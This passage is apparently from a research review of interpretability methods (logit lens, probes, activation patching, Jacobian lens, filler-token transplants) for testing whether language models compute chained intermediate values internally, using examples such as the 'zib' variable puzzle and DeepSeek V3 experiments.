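Models may differ more in how they carry out more complicated tasks. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that, in three models of about a billion weights, the parts responsible for tasks that combine several operations differ between model designs. If this also holds for models above 70 billion weights, researchers would have to analyse each frontier model separately.

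Models from the same family have more in common. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the important parts of a smaller model to predict those of a larger one. This works best when going from the one-billion-weight Llama 3 model to the three-billion-weight one, and less well across bigger gaps. The gap between any of these models and GPT-6 Astra is probably much bigger.

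Guo and colleagues' three-layer transformer shows that ordinary training can produce a model that follows two dependent steps in a single pass. It also shows that a model can appear to do this while only guessing. A frontier model could have learned either method, so tests of frontier models need to distinguish between them.

We can infer much less about a large model from a small model's failure. Qwen3-8B already ranked the correct form first in every prompt of the endings test, and many current models are far larger. The 60% that Todd and colleagues' model scored on associativity doesn't mean Astra would struggle with it. Astra's perfect score on lookups doesn't show that it would do well either, because associativity also requires searching for the right facts, and Astra does badly on puzzles like KenKen that need a lot of search.

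Outsiders can't block attention inside Astra, but they can give the model the same kinds of prompt. They can ask only for the last ending of "wug", if it fits in one token, or for the value of c after a subtraction. For each question, they can work out in advance the answer each suspected shortcut would give, and count how often the model's wrong answers match one of these.

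## Finding and changing the intermediate values inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its method directly instead of inferring it from mistakes. They can save every hidden state from a run on the zib puzzle (zib = 4; mup = zib + 3; dax = 2 × mup − 5; what is dax − zib?), look for the intermediate values 7 (mup) and 9 (dax), and test whether replacing one changes the answer.

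### Reading a value

A model converts its last hidden state into scores for the next token by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. The logit lens applies the same operations to a hidden state from a lower layer. If h is that hidden state and W is the unembedding matrix,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a researcher does this at the last position of the zib puzzle in a model with 60 layers. If the likeliest number is 7 at layer 35, 9 at layer 45 and 5 at layer 58, the model seems to have worked through the definitions in order.

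The lens relies on lower layers representing numbers in the same way as the last layer. This is roughly true near the top of a model and often false further down, so failing to find a 7 is weak evidence that the model didn't compute one. If a 7 does appear, it may be an early guess at the answer rather than a step towards it. Because the numbers are so small, a 7 may also appear by chance, so the researcher should check how often it appears when mup has some other value.

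A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict a value from hidden states. Using one requires no assumption about how the language model represents numbers. To look for mup, the researcher would collect hidden states from thousands of versions of the puzzle and fit weights that predict the value of mup from each one. However, the probe may do the calculation itself. If a hidden state contains both the 4 and the 3, a weighted sum can add them, and the probe will output 7 even if the language model never computed it.

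*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) got very different results from the logit lens and a linear probe when studying how a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, handles expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3. With the logit lens, the intermediate value, here 9, was the top token at some layer in 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model solved, and only in layers 16 to 27. The linear probe could already predict the value well after the first layer.

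The model may have done the multiplication that early, but a probe could score well even if it hadn't, because the weighted sum 5a + 5b − 25 accounts for 88% of the variance in the product of two random digits a and b from 1 to 9. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also switched off attention one layer at a time. Switching it off in the first layer made 95.7% of the answers wrong, which shows that the model needs attention in that layer. They did not replace the 9 itself, so their results don't show whether the model used it.

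### Changing a value

In activation patching, a researcher saves hidden states from one run, the donor, and puts them into another run, the target. For the zib puzzle, the donor could define mup as zib + 6, which makes mup 10. The researcher copies the donor's hidden state at the semicolon after that definition into the target, a run on the original puzzle. If the later layers get mup's value from that position, the answer changes to 11.

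However, the copied hidden state may also contain the 6. If a later layer adds the 6 to zib, the answer is 11 even if no 10 had formed at the semicolon. A better donor reaches 10 differently, with zib = 8 and mup = zib + 2. Copying the 10 still gives 11, but copying the "plus 2" makes mup 6 and the answer 3.

Other outcomes are harder to interpret. If the answer becomes something unrelated, such as 8, the patch may just have damaged the calculation. If it stays at 5, the model may not use the semicolon, or it may have a second copy of the 7 elsewhere.

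Baherwani and colleagues investigated why Qwen3-235B counts variables better after a filler list of animals than after filler Fibonacci numbers. They copied hidden states from the animal runs into the Fibonacci runs. Replacing the hidden state at one filler position made no meaningful difference, but replacing hidden states across the filler in layers 0 to 30 closed over 90% of the performance gap. Patching only single positions might have misled them into concluding that the filler's hidden states didn't matter.

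### Readable values and used values

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside several of Anthropic's Claude models with a refined version of the logit lens. Their Jacobian lens first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix J:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own J, which describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. This makes hidden states readable at earlier layers. Researchers can also use the lens to swap one word for another within a hidden state without changing the rest.

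In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then did various tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of them. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so for that task it must have used a representation of the language other than the word in the lens.

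A model can also use a value that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the number of characters.

Numbers may be particularly hard to read and change. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped countries, months, animals and number words in simple questions, for example France for China in a question about the country's capital. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 cases, and the swaps worked poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers by some other route, or its internal representation of 7 may not closely match the token "7".

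A model that merges the definitions of mup and dax into 2z + 1 would be even harder to detect, because no single token stands for that formula. Patching could help. If changing the 7 never affects the output, but changing zib's 4 to a 6 in a late layer correctly gives 7, the model may have merged the definitions before it used zib.

### A chain of values in DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues both read and changed intermediate values on a task very similar to the zib puzzle. In one of their prompts, bec is 50, cad is 2bec − 21, and the model must find 2cad − 29. The intermediate values are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables.

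Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the chain at the position where it had to answer. The logit lens showed the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. This is strong evidence that a large general-purpose model can compute a series of values in one pass from definitions it has only just seen.

For runs without filler, the evidence comes only from reading the intermediate values, because the researchers transplanted hidden information only in runs with filler. The result is also an average over 500 puzzles, so the values might not appear in this order in every puzzle. The model gets fewer than a third of such puzzles right without filler. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as visual rather than quantitative.

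With 25 dots after the question, the same values spread across the dots, and earlier steps still appeared in lower layers. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give the model more room for its usual single-pass calculation, and their hidden states don't look like those during written reasoning.

Adding filler also changed the model's attention. In questions that add a number to a remembered fact, 15.8% of the answer position's attention at layer 40 went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, only 3% or 4% did. When the filler was 100 dots, 18% went to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

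### Decoding the dots

To read values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues took the hidden states above the filler tokens in the upper half of the model and applied the logit lens. For each token in the vocabulary, they subtracted its average probability across all the puzzles, which mostly removes tokens that always score highly. They then added up the remainders over all these layers and positions:

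score(token) = Σ (p(token) − average p(token))

They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and prompted it to guess the values or names the first model had been using. The prompt didn't include the original question or answer. On questions that the studied models answered correctly with filler, Sonnet's top two guesses contained the right values 82% to 94% of the time across the four kinds of task and two models.

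The judge, Sonnet, used some knowledge of its own. For a question about the sum of two atomic numbers, the list began with the Chinese word for boron (element 5) and "Neptune" (neptunium is element 93), with "93" and "5" a little lower. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82.3% to 39.2%. Most of the remaining successes must have come from clues such as the names of elements.

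The equations contain no such clues, and the judge made almost no difference there. The table shows how often each value in the chain was among the highest-scoring numbers for DeepSeek V3.

| Value | In the example | In the top two numbers | In the top ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 2% | 51% |
| First product | 100 | 11% | 64% |
| Variable in the question | 79 | 82% | 97% |
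| Second product | 158 | 61% | 93% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% | 80% |

Chance explains almost none of this result. When the researchers scored each puzzle against the list from a different puzzle, the correct values were among the top five numbers less than 2% of the time.

The evidence is much better for 79 and 158 than for 100. DeepSeek V3 may compute 100 in the lower half of the model, which this method doesn't cover, or it may go from 50 to 79 without computing 100 as a separate step. The starting value is hard to find at the dots even though the calculation depends on it, perhaps because attention can retrieve it from the prompt.

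The same method may help explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two atomic numbers right, the sum was among the top two numbers 21.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% when it got the sum wrong. The two atomic numbers were still readable in the wrong answers, so Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalled both facts but failed to combine them. However, they searched only for the correct sum, so their test can't distinguish a model that never added the numbers from one that added them incorrectly, for example by adding 74 and 6 and getting 82.

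### What the transplants prove

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information in the dots. They replaced the keys and values of 100 dots in every layer with those from a run on another puzzle. Attention uses these keys and values to pass information from the dots to later positions.

The two puzzles had the same final calculation but different intermediate values. Suppose cad is 79 in the target and 60 in the donor. If the model uses the 60 from the donor's dots, it will answer 2 × 60 − 29 = 91 instead of 2 × 79 − 29 = 129.

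Across 409 pairs of puzzles, the donor's answer typically rose from the 236th most likely token to the 15th. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the donor's answer in only 6.4%.

The rise in rank is good evidence that the dots carry information about the particular puzzle and that the model uses it. Random damage could change many answers, but it would be unlikely to favour the donor's answer so consistently.

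The 6.4% is low partly because the transplant left the target's own information in place. The answer position could still attend to the original question, and DeepSeek V3 can solve some of these puzzles without filler. The answer position may often have received a 60 from the dots and a 79 from elsewhere. In 28% of cases the answer changed to neither the original nor the donor's, which could be a mixture of the two or confusion. A rise to 15th place would also be possible if the dots carried only the answer's approximate size.

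A more serious limitation is that the transplant copied everything at the dots, which often includes the second product and the finished answer as well as the middle value. Because both puzzles had the same final calculation, copying the donor's 60 and copying its finished 91 lead to the same reply. The experiment therefore can't show that the model took the middle value from the dots and calculated the answer from it. A better test would change the target's final calculation to 3cad − 29. A transplanted 60 would then give 151, while a transplanted answer would still give 91.

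Another of their experiments came closer to isolating one value by using sums of two atomic numbers, with the donor and target differing in only one element. With 50 dots, there were 53 filler positions, and the logit lens found the first atomic number reasonably often at only 12 of them. Transplanting those 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 places, nearly as much as the 70 places from transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by only 12 places. The effect therefore came mostly from the positions where the researchers could read the number. Even with all 53 transplanted, the model gave the donor's answer only 7.4% of the time.

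### Changing a step without filler

Swapping intermediate values inside Claude models provides evidence that is missing from Brauer and colleagues' runs without filler, although mostly for remembered facts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model continues with "8". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6".

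They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and other replacements of the same kind. The answer changed as intended in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the 6.4% from the dots. One likely reason is that the researchers changed the value at every position, which left fewer copies of the old value for the model to use.

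Anthropic researchers found a similar pattern in 2025 by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so one answer can come partly from two steps and partly from a shortcut.

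Such swaps might instead work because the internal direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8", so swapping in "ant" also swaps in some "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as they should if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

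*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, finds this persuasive. The reviewer also reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. But for some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer worked about equally well, which weakens the case for two separate steps in those prompts.

The arithmetic example is closer to the zib puzzle. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21 becoming the top token about 71% of the way up the model, 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching showed that the values affect the answer at the same depths. According to the review, a method that doesn't use the lens gave the same bands of layers, so the lens is unlikely to have created the pattern.

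This is the clearest example of dependent steps in a frontier model, since the model must compute each number from the one before. But the expression has no invented names, so it doesn't test whether the model can also find the right definition at each step, as DeepSeek V3 had to do.

### All the work in the last column

Other experiments suggest a less orderly process. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least computation that still lets a model solve problems such as 42 + 20 − 15. They studied Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with an average over many problems that had the same token in the same place. This removes any information about the other numbers from that hidden state. They then let only the last position read from the others, and only in the next two layers.

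On problems of the form A + B + C, this restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. The model can therefore do all the adding in the last column, without first adding A and B at an earlier position and retrieving the total later. DeepSeek V3 also formed its intermediate values in the last column when it had no filler.

The result is weak evidence about the order of the steps, because a model could add three numbers at once without forming the sum of the first two. In that case, there may be no intermediate value to find. This shortcut is harder in the zib puzzle, which doubles mup and then subtracts from it, though a model could still merge the definitions.

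The restricted model also failed on the format closest to an invented code, a line of Python that assigned numbers to the variables a and b and then printed their sum. The full Llama 3 8B got 99.9% of these right, but the restricted version kept only 0.1% of those correct answers. Connecting a name to its number evidently needs something that the restrictions removed, so we can't assume that a model does all its work on zib, mup and dax in the last column.

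### Heuristics within a step

According to Mamidanna and colleagues, Nikankin and others argued in 2024 that language models do even a single sum with a collection of heuristics, each of which works for a limited range of inputs, rather than with a tidy procedure. For 4 + 3, one heuristic might favour answers between 6 and 8 and another might favour odd answers, and together they would pick out 7.

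This resembles the "bag of tricks" that Block worried about, but it concerns how a model carries out a step, not whether it takes one. The analysis also covered only calculations with two numbers, so it couldn't show how a model combines several steps.

A model that relies on heuristics may handle some ranges of numbers better than others. A patch that replaces 7 with 10 could fail just because the model is worse at doubling 10. Testers should try many replacement values before concluding that the model doesn't use mup.

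### Answers that appear before the steps

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that models work through a chain of facts in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two to four real facts. To read a hidden state, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies the state into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. The second prompt contained descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the copied state replaced the final name in the prompt.

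For four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each result first became readable at the last position.

| Result | First readable layer |
|---|---|
| First hop | 19.4 |
| Second hop | 13.2 |
| Third hop | 6.1 |
| Fourth hop (the answer) | 4.2 |

A person would find these results in the opposite order. The first result became readable earlier at another position, the name that the question starts from, but on average not until layer 5.6. The researchers did not see this reversal in two-hop questions, which may be why earlier studies, mostly of two-hop questions, found the results appearing in order.

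An early readable answer may be only a guess. If a question ends by asking for an official language, the model can favour "English" before it has identified the country. Liu and colleagues compare this to intuition, and suggest that the model first recalls many possible facts and then selects among them in its deeper layers. Readings from low layers are also noisy, although the inversion for four-hop questions remained after they tried to filter out the noise.

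They then corrupted hidden states to test whether these early answers matter. In GPT-J, corrupting the low layers at the last few tokens did more harm than corrupting them at the starting name, as expected if the model relied on early guesses. In the stronger Llama 3, it did much less harm. So the early answer was readable in Llama 3 but probably had little influence, while the information about the starting name mattered more.

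These results come from questions about remembered facts, where a model can associate the question's words with likely answers. An invented code provides far fewer such clues. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat the order in which values become readable as proof of sequential reasoning, but it is only weak evidence that the same inversion would occur with invented rules.

### Invented symbols in small models

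Small transformers trained on invented symbols can compute steps that depend on each other in an order that researchers might not expect. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Brinkmann and others of a transformer that finds paths through trees of symbols. It works backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, and uses other token positions as working memory for separate parts of the path. Someone who expected the path to form from its starting point would find the later parts first, even though the model follows a strict sequence.

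Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a case in which a model forms the intermediate value but can't use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about made-up entities, so it had to remember the facts instead of reading them from the prompt. During training, the model saw every fact on its own and some facts combined into two-hop questions. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If the model had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance.

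The logit lens showed the intermediate entity by layer 5. To test whether the model represented that entity consistently, Zhang and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. As training went on, the answer stayed correct more often, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time.

The model failed at the second hop on the questions it never learned to answer. When a model learns a fact in isolation, its lower layers can find the answer, and its upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Training therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up the next fact from an intermediate entity.

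Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the upper and lower halves of the model share the same weights, as in a looped transformer. The intermediate entity then went back into layers that had learned to look up facts, and the model could answer all the kinds of two-hop question they tested. Biran and others had tried a related repair on ordinary language models in 2024 by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the second hop. Brauer and colleagues report that this corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers.
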